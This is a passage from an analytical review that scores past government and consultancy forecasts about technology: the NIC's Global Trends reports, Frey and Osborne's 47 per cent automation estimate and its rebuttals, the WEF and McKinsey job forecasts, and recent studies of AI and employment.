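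| Authoritarian governments are likely to use more data to monitor people | China did so before 2021 and still does | Held |
| AI benefits almost every aspect of life by 2040 | More than a billion people use it, for some aspects more than others | Not yet due |
| AI transforms almost all industries and disrupts the global labour force | It has changed programming most, and many other industries little | Not yet due |

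The four claims that held deserve little credit, because they describe developments that had begun before March 2021. The only numerical forecast whose date has passed was wrong by a factor of three. The NIC took it from unnamed "some estimates", which presumably came from companies or analysts who assumed an early boom would continue, as did the forecasters behind the WEF's trillion-sensor forecast.

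The NIC's largest figure for biotechnology is hard to check, even though it has a year attached. The NIC wrote that biotechnology could affect 20 per cent of the world's economic activity by 2040. It reported that the sector made up 5.1 per cent of the American economy in 2019 and, on a broader definition, as much as 10 per cent of Europe's. To reach 20 per cent in 21 years, the share would have to grow by 6.7 per cent a year on the narrow definition (5.1 × 1.067²¹ ≈ 20), but by only 3.4 per cent a year on the broad one. The NIC did not say which definition it meant for the world, so someone checking the claim in 2040 could probably judge it right or wrong depending on which statistics they used.

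In a paragraph headed "Data Will Be King", the NIC wrote that countries and companies already collecting data would have the advantage. Data did matter a great deal, but the section mentions computing power only once, in a list of things that make AI possible. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China because it had concluded that chips were the part of AI it could control. One might have expected the NIC, which advises that government, to foresee this.

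### A forecast that cannot fail

The chapter also has a chart of AI's trajectory from 1970 to 2060. One side shows systems that perform a single task, including antilock brakes, aircraft autopilots, spam filters, facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. The other side shows artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the NIC defined as a system that may match or exceed a human's capacity to understand and learn. That side is labeled "AGI emergence and capability are unclear".

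No later event could prove this statement wrong, because it describes what people knew in 2021. It would be equally true if AGI had arrived in 2022 or if it never arrives. Someone might still refute it by showing that the answer was already clear in 2021.

The label is defensible because the NIC had no good basis for a date, and saying so is better than inventing one. AGI is also hard to forecast by date, since people still disagree about which systems would count. A specific year would have given officials false confidence, which was Treverton's reason for taking the year off the cover in 2017.

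But a forecaster can be very uncertain and still judge some outcomes unlikely. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 352 who replied gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45. Despite that wide spread, a reader could conclude that AGI was improbable by 2025 but plausible within a working lifetime. The word "unclear" supports neither conclusion, and it isn't on the official scale of likelihood for American intelligence analysts, which includes "unlikely" (20 to 45 per cent) and "roughly even chance" (45 to 55 per cent).

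The NIC could also have avoided the argument over definitions by forecasting narrower events. It might have written any of these in March 2021:

- By 2030 a single program will probably pass the written examinations that American doctors and lawyers take.
- It is unlikely that by 2025 a program will write working software from a description in ordinary English.
- There is about a 10 per cent chance that by 2030 software will do most office jobs without help.

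The statement about examinations would have held, since OpenAI's GPT-4 passed them in 2023. The one about software would have failed. If "unlikely" meant 30 per cent, its Brier score would have been (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, which is bad, but the NIC could have learned from it. The one about office jobs would still be open. If "unclear" meant 50 per cent, its score would be 0.25 whatever happened, so the NIC could not score badly or learn from the result.

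### What the chart had no place for

The chart's more serious weakness is that it has only two categories, programs that perform one specific task and programs that match a human being. The AI systems that mattered most from 2022 to 2026 fell between them. A single language model could summarise a contract, correct a program and explain a blood test, yet make mistakes that no competent clerk would make. By late 2026 the best models worked alone on long software projects and had solved open problems in mathematics, but people still disagreed about whether to call them AGI.

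There was evidence for this before the NIC went to press. In mid-2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples of each, without separate training for those tasks. The 2021 edition's technology chapter does not mention language models. The NIC's failure to mention deep learning in 2012 was partly bad luck, because the decisive result came weeks before publication, but in 2021 it had had nine months to consider GPT-3.

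The omission affected the report's conclusions. The NIC expected AI to improve "software for everyday tasks" and personalised education by 2040, but people were already using chatbots for both by 2023. A ministry that planned for these changes in the 2030s would have been unprepared. The NIC also expected countries to need retraining programmes, but did not suggest that programmers' work might be among the first to change.

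Global Trends 2040 was better on synthetic media. It said such media could distort the truth and destabilise societies at a scale and speed that would dwarf the disinformation of 2021. The tools arrived quickly. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. In the same month an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Neither case destabilised a society, and the word "could" makes the prediction too vague to score.

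The NIC was also earlier than most official bodies in treating AI as a possible danger to humanity. In 2017 it wrote that existential risks from some uses of AI, gene editing and synthetic biology "are real", and in 2021 it listed "runaway AI" beside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It gave no probabilities for these risks either. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

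### The end of the series

The next edition was due in 2025 and would have been the first since ChatGPT's release. It could have shown what the NIC thought of AGI after four years of rapid progress. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was eliminating the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC unit that wrote Global Trends.

The closure was part of a plan to shrink Gabbard's office by nearly half and save more than $700 million a year. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* estimates savings for four other bodies that ODNI cut back or closed, but not for the Strategic Futures Group. It gives political reasons for closing the group, accusing it of neglecting its purpose and members of a "deep state" of using it to "push a partisan political agenda". Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft of the 2025 edition and found that it broke professional standards of analysis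 to promote an agenda contrary to all of the President's national security priorities.

ODNI did not publish the 2025 draft or say which passages were at fault, so outsiders cannot check the charge. Nor can they judge whether the draft kept to the NIC's statement in the 2021 edition that "we do not advocate policy positions or preferences". Part of the charge is odd, because the official standards for American intelligence require analysis to be independent of political considerations. A long-range forecast slanted to oppose a president's priorities would break those standards, but one that is merely awkward for those priorities would not.

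According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials gave *The New York Times* another explanation. They said the report's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the series ever had a political agenda and said its loss could leave the country unprepared for threats such as climate change. He called the attack on the analysts' professionalism "basically offensive and wrong".

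Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence analyst, defended the series in a *National Interest* column, which the site QOSHE reposted as *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He wrote that earlier editions had "presciently identified possibilities" such as global pandemics. That is true, and the 2012 list of Black Swans is the best example. But Horowitz and Tetlock had already complained that such lists let somebody claim success whatever happens. Neither side cited a count of how often the reports had been right.

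The NIC survived. It took over some of the work of the offices that Gabbard cut and still helps prepare the intelligence agencies' yearly public report to Congress on threats to the United States (ODNI, 2026). Reviving Global Trends would take time, because a president would first have to hire a new team. Straight Arrow News pointed out that staff need months to prepare an edition and do most of the work under the outgoing administration.

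## Forecasts of jobs lost to automation (2013 to 2018)

By 2017, when the NIC warned that AI and automation threatened "vast swaths of current jobs", researchers and consultants had spent four years estimating how many jobs were at risk. The best-known estimate came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. They estimated that about 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning that computer-controlled equipment could take over the job. By August 2019 Google Scholar listed more than 4,100 works that cited the paper.

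### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne started from a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation. They matched it to 2010 employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations with 138 million jobs, about 97 per cent of the total.

For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each job description and asked whether the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could do every task in it. They answered yes for 37 occupations, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and no for 33, including surgeons, lawyers and plumbers.

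A classifier, a program that learns to sort things from labelled examples, extended the labels to the other occupations. It used nine scores from the database, which Frey and Osborne had picked to measure three "engineering bottlenecks". They expected these to hold machines back for another decade or two:

- perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces)
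- creative intelligence (originality and knowledge of the fine arts)
- social intelligence (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others)

For each occupation, the classifier estimated a number *f*, higher for jobs that look easier to automate, and converted it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and an *f* of 0.85 gives 0.7. The method, a Gaussian process, assumes that occupations with similar scores have similar values of *f*. An occupation unlike any of the labelled ones ends up near 0.5, because the examples contain no information about it.

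Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability of automation above 0.7 as high-risk, and these occupations accounted for 47 per cent of the jobs. Another 19 per cent of jobs were at medium risk, and 33 per cent were at low risk, with a probability below 0.3.

To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89 per cent of the time. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong, because a classifier trained on mistaken labels will reproduce the mistakes.

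The classifier's results also contradicted some of the labels, which Frey and Osborne regarded as a way of correcting their own errors. They had labelled waiters as safe, but the classifier gave waiters a 0.94 probability of automation. About 2.2 million Americans waited tables in 2010, so this one change accounts for about 1.6 of the 47 percentage points.

The 47 per cent total also depends on the 0.7 probability cut-off, which excludes all delivery van drivers (0.69) and includes all heavy lorry drivers (0.79). It is therefore not an estimate of the share of jobs that will be lost to automation, even on Frey and Osborne's own probabilities.

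### How the estimate became a forecast

Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They noted that cheap labour, regulators and public resistance could all slow automation, and they considered only jobs that existed in 2010.

Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" (2013) made it easy to mistake its estimates of which jobs could be automated for a forecast of job losses. They wrote that the high-risk jobs might be automatable within "perhaps a decade or two", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. They also wrote that computers were likely to replace most transport workers and the bulk of office support staff, and that truck driving "will soon be automated".

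Others repeated the estimate without its caveats. In its 2015 survey report the World Economic Forum wrote that up to 47 per cent of American jobs were "highly likely to become computerized in the next 10-20 years". The original estimate concerned what equipment could do over an unspecified period, but the Forum presented it as a forecast of what employers would do within 20 years. In November 2015 Andy Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, used the same method to suggest that 15 million British jobs and 80 million American ones could be at risk. The BBC built an online quiz in which readers could look up the chance that a robot would take their job.

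Frey and Osborne cited the estimate in MGI's 2013 report that software could do the work of about 140 million knowledge workers, but left out the report's lower figure of 110 million.

The World Economic Forum's version of the forecast can be tested, but its twenty years don't end until about 2033. For it to come true, automation would have to eliminate about 65 million of the jobs that existed in 2010. American employers had about 23 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, but new jobs could hide losses in that total, so employment in the high-risk occupations is a better check. The changes below come from Bureau of Labor Statistics figures and cover roughly 2012 to 2023.

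| Occupation | Probability of computerisation | Change in American jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | Fell by more than half |
| Bank tellers | 0.98 | Fell by about a third |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | Little change |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | Rose by more than a third |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | Rose by about a fifth |
| Heavy lorry drivers | 0.79 | Rose by more than a quarter |

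Employment of telemarketers and bank tellers fell, as Frey and Osborne's ranking implied. But the ranking put restaurant cooks at almost the same risk of automation as tellers, and the number of restaurant cooks grew by several hundred thousand.

### The OECD's 9 per cent

The main rebuttal was a paper for the OECD, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016). It estimated that on average only 9 per cent of jobs in 21 countries were automatable, ranging from 6 per cent in Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

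Arntz and colleagues objected that Frey and Osborne had assumed machines would take over whole occupations. People with the same job title often do different things, and high-risk occupations usually include some tasks that are hard to automate. For instance, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but in an international survey about three-quarters of these clerks said their work involved teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues used the survey to estimate a separate probability for each worker.

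Much of the gap between 9 and 47 per cent comes from combining estimates for individual workers with the cut-off at 0.7. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a 0.8 probability of automation. All 100 count as high-risk. If estimates for individual workers are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, only 25 workers are above 0.7. This reduces the average probability by a quarter but the number of jobs "at risk" by three-quarters.

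Two years later the OECD published a second estimate, by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. According to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), they found that 14 per cent of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 0.7, and another 32 per cent had a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. A third of jobs in Slovakia were in the top group, but only 6 per cent in Norway. The two groups add up to 46 per cent, so a journalist could write a calm headline using the 14 per cent figure or an alarming one using the total.

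GeekWire reported that Nedelkoska and Quintini considered their results more realistic than those of 2013 because they had 4,656 observations of individual workers, while Frey and Osborne had 70 labelled occupations. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the 4,656 people worked in occupations that Frey and Osborne had labelled, and each person was given their occupation's label. Arntz and colleagues had also built on the 2013 probabilities. All sides relied on the same few judgements about what machines could do, and disagreed about how to count jobs.

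Frey and Osborne replied in 2018, on the website of Oxford's Martin School, that people had wrongly taken their figure as a prophecy of mass unemployment. They also criticised the 2016 OECD model for using workers' sex, age, education and pay, since software that can prepare a tax return can do so regardless of who used to prepare it. That is a fair criticism of the 9 per cent estimate, but it does not justify assuming that machines take over whole occupations. The growing number of accountants suggests that Arntz and colleagues were right to reject that assumption.

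The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016) reported the 9 per cent figure fourteen months after the organisation had publicised the 47 per cent one. By then the Forum had also produced its own estimates.

### The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs reports

For the first *Future of Jobs* report, in January 2016, the WEF asked personnel chiefs at 371 large employers how their workforces would change by 2020. It scaled the answers up to fifteen economies with about 1.86 billion workers and concluded that they would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million. The forecast net loss of 5.1 million jobs made headlines around the world.

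The forecast change was about 0.27 per cent of the workforce, too small for employment statistics to detect. After its 2020 census, China alone cut its estimate of 2019 employment by about 20 million.

The pandemic makes the forecast even harder to score. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimates that world employment rose steadily until 2019 and that 114 million fewer people had jobs in 2020 than in 2019. American employers added nearly 12 million jobs between January 2015 and February 2020, then cut 22 million in two months. The fifteen economies may therefore have had fewer jobs at the end of 2020 than in 2015, as the WEF had forecast. But the forecast failed even if the totals might appear to confirm it, because the WEF expected new technology and social change to cause the losses, and there was no sign of a net loss until lockdowns began.

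The WEF expected two-thirds of the job losses to be in office and administrative work. The United States had about 21.8 million such jobs in both 2015 and 2018.

The second report, in September 2018, reached the opposite conclusion. The WEF expected that by 2022 a new division of labour between people and machines would displace 75 million jobs and create 133 million. The 313 companies in its survey expected to cut 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million. The WEF multiplied both numbers by about 76 to extrapolate to large firms worldwide.

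World employment rose by more than the forecast net gain of 58 million jobs between 2018 and 2022, but the working-age population was also growing. No statistical agency counts the jobs created by a change in the division of labour between people and machines, so the claim is too vague to score.

In the same survey, companies estimated that machines did 29 per cent of the hours of work in 2018 and would do 42 per cent in 2022. When the WEF asked again for its 2023 report, employers put the share of tasks done by machines at 34 per cent. Automation had advanced by about 5 percentage points instead of 13. The forecast was too early, even though it came from the people who decide what to automate. The WEF's respondents in 2015 had made the same kind of error about driverless cars and connected clothes.

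### MGI's dates for machines that match people

In January 2017 MGI published *A Future That Works*, which took the same approach as the OECD. It broke about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and judged each against 18 capabilities, such as sensory perception and understanding language. MGI concluded that existing technology could automate about half of the activities people are paid for, but fewer than 5 per cent of whole occupations.

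*A Future That Works*, a January 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), estimated that employers would have automated half of the work done in 2017 by about 2055, plus or minus 20 years. Slow automation therefore can't disprove the estimate before 2075. MGI's December 2017 report on jobs had a similar problem, because it estimated that automation might displace anywhere from almost no workers to 800 million worldwide by 2030.

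The dates for individual capabilities are much more informative, because MGI revised them in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* includes a chart comparing the original and revised approximate dates when machines would perform as well as a typical worker.

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
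| Understanding language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
| Generating new patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | 3 |

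MGI left the dates for sensory perception, generating language and articulating output where they were.

The table gives central estimates, but MGI also published the earliest plausible dates. In 2017 its earliest date for understanding language was 2027. It has since moved this to 2023, so by its own later estimate even its earliest 2017 forecast was four years too late.

MGI was judging its own forecasts, but other evidence supports its conclusion. In 2023, the year GPT-4 passed the medical and legal examinations, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave 256 people and three chatbots a standard creativity test that involved listing unusual uses for everyday objects. The chatbots scored higher than the average person, though the best human answers matched or beat theirs. The 2017 dates for language, creativity and reasoning were therefore too late. The revised date for language was correct,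 and the social and emotional dates are not yet due.

MGI moved its date for the automation of half of all work by much less, from 2055 to 2045, with a new range of 2030 to 2060. One reason is that companies take years to adopt a technology that works. Another is that generative AI helps little with physical jobs. According to McKinsey's summary, it raised the share of work that technology could automate by 39 percentage points for educators and 30 for business and legal professionals, but by only 4 for builders and farm workers.

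In November 2025 MGI estimated in *Agents, robots, and us* that existing technology could automate 57 per cent of American work hours. This was again a claim about capability. NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (2025) opened by warning of "accelerating job shifts across offices, warehouses, and services".

### Occupations that looked safe

MGI's revision also contradicted Frey and Osborne, who had found that better-paid and better-educated workers were safer from automation and concluded that computers would mainly replace people in low-skill, low-wage jobs.

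The most direct comparison is with a 2025 study by Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft. They analysed 200,000 anonymous conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot and ranked occupations by how well the chatbot's work matched their tasks. This kind of measure, which economists call exposure, shows where AI could replace or help people, but not whether they will lose their jobs.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation (2013) | Place in Microsoft's ranking (2025) |
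|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | Among the top ten |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | Among the top forty |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | First |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | Among the bottom forty |
| Roofers | 0.90 | Among the bottom forty |
| Packaging machine operators | 0.98 | Among the bottom forty |

The comparison is partly unfair because Copilot is a chatbot and cannot do physical work, whereas Frey and Osborne were also considering robots. But robots have not taken over roofing or dishwashing either, while AI models have written publishable prose and solved open problems in mathematics.

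Frey and Osborne's classifier effectively treated creative and social skills, but not manual dexterity, as protection against automation. The average originality score was 51 in low-risk occupations and 32 in high-risk ones, while the average manual dexterity scores were 22 and 36. Although Frey and Osborne had named dexterity as one of three bottlenecks to automation, the jobs that demanded the most of it tended to be rated as riskier. Dexterity has turned out to be the most durable of the three.

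"The Future of Employment" (2013) argued that creativity was hard to automate mainly because people cannot state their creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. It attributed chatbots' failure to pass for human to the difficulty of putting common sense into words. Both arguments assume that somebody has to write down what the machine needs to know.

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine discovering the rules for a left turn across traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had cars that could drive themselves. "The Future of Employment" (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, begins with this example. Frey and Osborne concluded that with enough data, machines could do many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Oddly, they applied this to driving but not to conversation or art, both of which language models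 later learned from enormous collections of examples.

Frey and Osborne also expected that persuasion would not soon be automated. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

Frey and Osborne were far more perceptive about software in the text of "The Future of Employment" (2013) than in its table of occupations. They wrote that "Even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable", and that algorithms might learn from large databases of code to write programs to a person's specification. Today's coding models work in much this way. Yet their classifier gave applications developers a 0.04 probability of computerisation, presumably because the job scores high on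 originality. None of the nine scores it used measured how much material an occupation produces that a machine could learn from, such as programmers' public code.

### AI and employment since 2022

Exposed occupations have not disappeared, but some have started to shrink, beginning with freelance work, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. On a large online marketplace, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that postings for writing jobs fell by about 30 per cent relative to postings for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17 per cent after image generators appeared. Frey and Osborne had given graphic designers a 0.08 probability of automation.

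Among employees, the clearest evidence of job losses is for young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford studied the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They reported in August 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. The number of software developers that age had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak, while older developers kept their jobs. Rising interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies explain some of the fall. But the 13 per cent gap remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole company.

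Other studies have found little or no effect on workers as a whole. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on pay or hours larger than about 1 per cent. Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. In March 2026 Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the question, reported no systematic rise in unemployment among American workers in the most exposed occupations, but tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into them.

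These results are compatible because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, and a company that wants fewer junior staff can stop recruiting them, which affects national job totals slowly and only slightly. By December 2026 those totals had not fallen by anything close to half, or even by the OECD's 9 per cent.

Frey has since measured one of these effects. He and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American regions where people used Google Translate more or less often. They estimated in 2025 that, without machine translation, the country would have added about 28,000 more translators' jobs between 2010 and 2023, a period mostly before ChatGPT's release.

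Frey and Osborne reassessed their original paper in 2024. They accepted that AI had become capable of some creative and social work, and argued that tasks people can do remotely were now among the most exposed, while meeting in person still offered some protection. They also expected generative AI to let less skilled people do work that once required experts. Professionals might then face more competition and lower pay without losing their jobs, as taxi drivers did after Uber arrived.

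## Which kinds of claim held up

Five of the six cases yield verdicts on 67 technology claims, but seven of these are not yet due and five are too vague to score, which leaves 55. The sixth case, on lost jobs, adds three claims with clear verdicts, and all three failed: the WEF's 2016 forecast of a net loss of jobs, employers' 2018 forecast that machines would do 42 per cent of working hours by 2022, and MGI's 2017 estimates of when machines would match people at language, creativity and reasoning, which count as one claim because MGI made them together.

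### The count by type of claim

Some adoption claims give a number, such as 10 per cent of cars, and others state only that a technology will spread. Predictions of first events, such as the first sale of an implantable phone, count as capability claims, because a single working example makes them true.

| Type of claim | Example | Held | Partly held | Failed | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
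| Costs and quantities | Battery packs cost about $160 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 44% |
| Capability | Software handles requests in ordinary language | 9 | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Adoption, with a number | 10% of cars on American roads are driverless by 2025 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Spread, with no number | 3D printing begins to replace some mass production | 6 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| Economic, job and social effects | Software does the work of 110–140 million people | 1 | 1 | 6 | 13% |
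| All scored claims | | 20 | 11 | 27 | 34% |
| Omissions (not in the total) | Language models, in the 2021 *Global Trends* | – | – | 6 | – |

Omissions have no success rate, because nobody can list everything a report might have covered. Four of the six omissions concern AI. The NIC and the European Union's institute barely mentioned it in 2012, none of the WEF's 21 thresholds involved a machine that could converse or write, and the NIC left out language models in 2021. The other two are armies' mass use of cheap drones, which the NIC did not foresee in 2012, and LED lighting, which probably belonged on MGI's list.

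A reasonable reader could reverse several of these verdicts. The forecast of a robotic pharmacist was wrong if the robot has to advise patients, and Kazakhstan's AI director doesn't count if a director must hold the post lawfully. The forecast of a city without traffic lights was right if Bhutan's capital counts, and the NIC's forecast of disruption in American labour markets was right if slight disruption is enough. The NIC's solar forecast would be excluded if it applied only where governments had withdrawn their support.

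Nine of the twenty successes also described things that already existed or were well under way when the forecasters wrote. These nine are the robotic pharmacist, four claims from the NIC's 2012 report (on data, robots, GM crops and gene sequencing) and four from its 2021 report. The last column leaves them out.

| Type of claim | As scored | Doubtful cases fail | Doubtful cases succeed or drop out | Without claims already coming true |
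|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and quantities | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| Capability | 9 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 3 of 11 |
| Adoption, with a number | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Spread, with no number | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Economic, job and social effects | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| All scored claims | 20 of 58 | 18 of 58 | 22 of 57 | 11 of 49 |

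Claims about adoption numbers and effects do worst in every column. The order of the other three types changes from column to column, and the good record of capability claims depends heavily on easy predictions.

None of the 14 adoption numbers held up, but that result is less solid than it looks because 12 of them come from the World Economic Forum's (WEF) 2015 survey. Other adoption forecasts that the publishers quoted also did badly. In 2015 the WEF wrote that more than 50 billion devices would be online by 2020, over twice the number in 2025. The NIC's later estimate was also too high.

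The boundary between quantities and adoption also affects the count. MGI's projection from the existing number of internet users counts as a quantity, while the WEF's questions about when 90 per cent of people would be online or have smartphones count as adoption. Counting the WEF items as quantities would lower the quantities row from 4 of 9 to 4 of 11.

### Directions and dates

Every claim that a technology would spread came at least partly true when the claim didn't include a number. This is partly because such claims are easy to satisfy. Forecasters usually write about technologies that are already growing, and most of those keep growing for a while.

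Comparing claims about the same technology is fairer, and in both cases here the general claim held up better than the numerical one. The NIC expected 3D printing to begin replacing some mass production, which it did. Most of the WEF's respondents expected 5 per cent of consumer products to be 3D-printed by 2025, but the share is still far below 1 per cent. The EU's institute correctly expected 4G to spread through well-governed developing countries. The WEF's respondents expected nine in ten people worldwide to be online by 2025, but about three in four were.

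Some forecasts also got the direction of change wrong. The EU's institute expected Weibo to become a platform for free speech and firms in rich countries to lead in clean energy. The WEF's respondents expected free storage to become unlimited, but companies reduced it. Each of these forecasts depended on what a government or company would choose to do. Forecasters were much better at predicting whether engineers would keep improving a technology.

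Of the 27 failed predictions, 20 were too early, two were too late and five were wrong in some other way. Fifteen of the 20 come from the WEF's 2015 survey, so the other reports were too early only five times and too late twice. Calling a prediction "too early" also assumes that the event will eventually happen, and a few, such as the implantable phone, may not.

### Late products and falling costs

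Forecasts about software did not consistently hold up better than forecasts about physical products, though physical products might be expected to take longer, especially if regulators have to approve them. Driverless cars, connected clothes, GM rice and printed livers all came later than forecast or have not come at all. But solar panels and batteries are also physical products, in a heavily regulated industry, and both spread faster than most forecasters expected. Free unlimited storage and property records on blockchains needed no new hardware, and neither became normal.

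How much people have to change to adopt a technology seems to matter more. Power companies can add solar panels without households replacing anything. Driverless cars need regulators to approve them and people to replace cars that still work. Chatbots ran on phones and computers that people already owned, and more than a billion people were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. Blockchain property records also fit this pattern, because land registries and courts would have to accept them.

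Urgency can override all this. Regulators approved a new type of vaccine within a year of Covid-19's discovery, and Ukraine built a drone industry during a war. Distinctions like this one are also easy to find once the outcomes are known, so it needs testing on forecasts that are still open.

It is often said that forecasters underestimate how fast technology gets cheaper. The reports made claims about five falling costs, and the record is mixed:

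| Cost | Forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity | NIC, 2012 | Fell much faster |
| Electric-car batteries | MGI, 2013 | Fell faster |
| Reading a human genome | MGI, 2013 | Fell roughly as forecast, or a little more slowly |
| Data storage | NIC, 2012 | Falling much more slowly |
| Computer memory | NIC, 2012 | Falling much more slowly |

Underestimates of how fast solar costs would fall were widespread. The U.S. Army's *Emerging Science and Technology Trends* (2016), a synthesis of 32 forecasts that looks ahead to 2045, put the cost of solar at less than 80 cents per watt and said that it could fall below 50 cents "over the next 20 years". That was literally true, but solar modules passed that mark within about a year, and by 2024 they cost around 10 cents per watt.

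Memory and storage, like solar panels, had been getting cheaper for decades when the NIC wrote, so a long fall in price did not guarantee that prices would keep falling at the same pace.

### How alike the lists were

The Army's synthesis offers a way to compare the reports of the period. FutureScout, a consultancy, prepared it from reports that governments, companies and think tanks had published in the previous five years, including *Global Trends 2030* and MGI's *Disruptive Technologies*. The analysts copied out 690 statements about trends. Software grouped statements that used similar words, giving more weight to rare words, and the analysts adjusted the groups by hand. They ended up with 24 trends in science and technology.

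All thirteen technologies in *Global Trends 2030* have a counterpart among the 24, as do eleven of MGI's twelve. The exception is the automation of knowledge work, which MGI had valued highly. The nearest entry, on the changing nature of work, is about freelancing and crowdfunding.

The analysts also counted how many reports mentioned each trend, leaving out two that discussed technology only in general terms.

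| Trend | Reports that mentioned it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 23 |
| 3D printing | 19 |
| Data analytics | 16 |
| Social media ("social empowerment") | 16 |
| Cyber security | 15 |
| Human augmentation | 13 |
| Internet of things | 13 |
| Synthetic biology | 9 |
| Energy | 8 |
| Quantum computing | 7 |
| Artificial intelligence | No entry of its own |

The U.S. Army suggested that a trend mentioned in many reports should have a better chance of a broad impact than one mentioned in few, though it acknowledged that experts can fall for hype. Ten years later, frequency of mention looks like a poor guide to impact. More than twice as many reports mentioned 3D printing as energy, yet solar panels and batteries have changed the world economy far more. This comparison is provisional because the trends run to 2045, and many of the 32 reports were about defence, where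 energy was a side issue.

The analysts discussed AI but spread it over several entries, as MGI had done in 2013, so it was not itself on their list of 24. They listed machine learning as something robots would need and deep learning as a tool for analysing data, and they cited AlphaGo's victory at Go, which came a month before publication. They also expected software "bots" to take over roles in customer service and teaching.

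Artificial intelligence appeared in the 2017 edition of the U.S. Army's *Emerging Science and Technology Trends*, which reduced the 2016 edition's list to ten trends and put "Robotics, artificial intelligence (AI), and automation" first. The 2017 edition drew on 52 reports, 32 of which the 2016 edition had also used, so new reports can explain only part of the change. The new method of grouping and the publicity for AlphaGo probably explain some of the rest.

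These lists of technologies change slowly. Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends* (2025), an account of NATO's priorities from a British conference centre, includes autonomy, space, biotechnology, human enhancement and quantum technologies, all of which have counterparts in the Army's 2016 list. AI is now listed separately, and NATO has removed data because it regards the field as mature.

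### Why the errors arose

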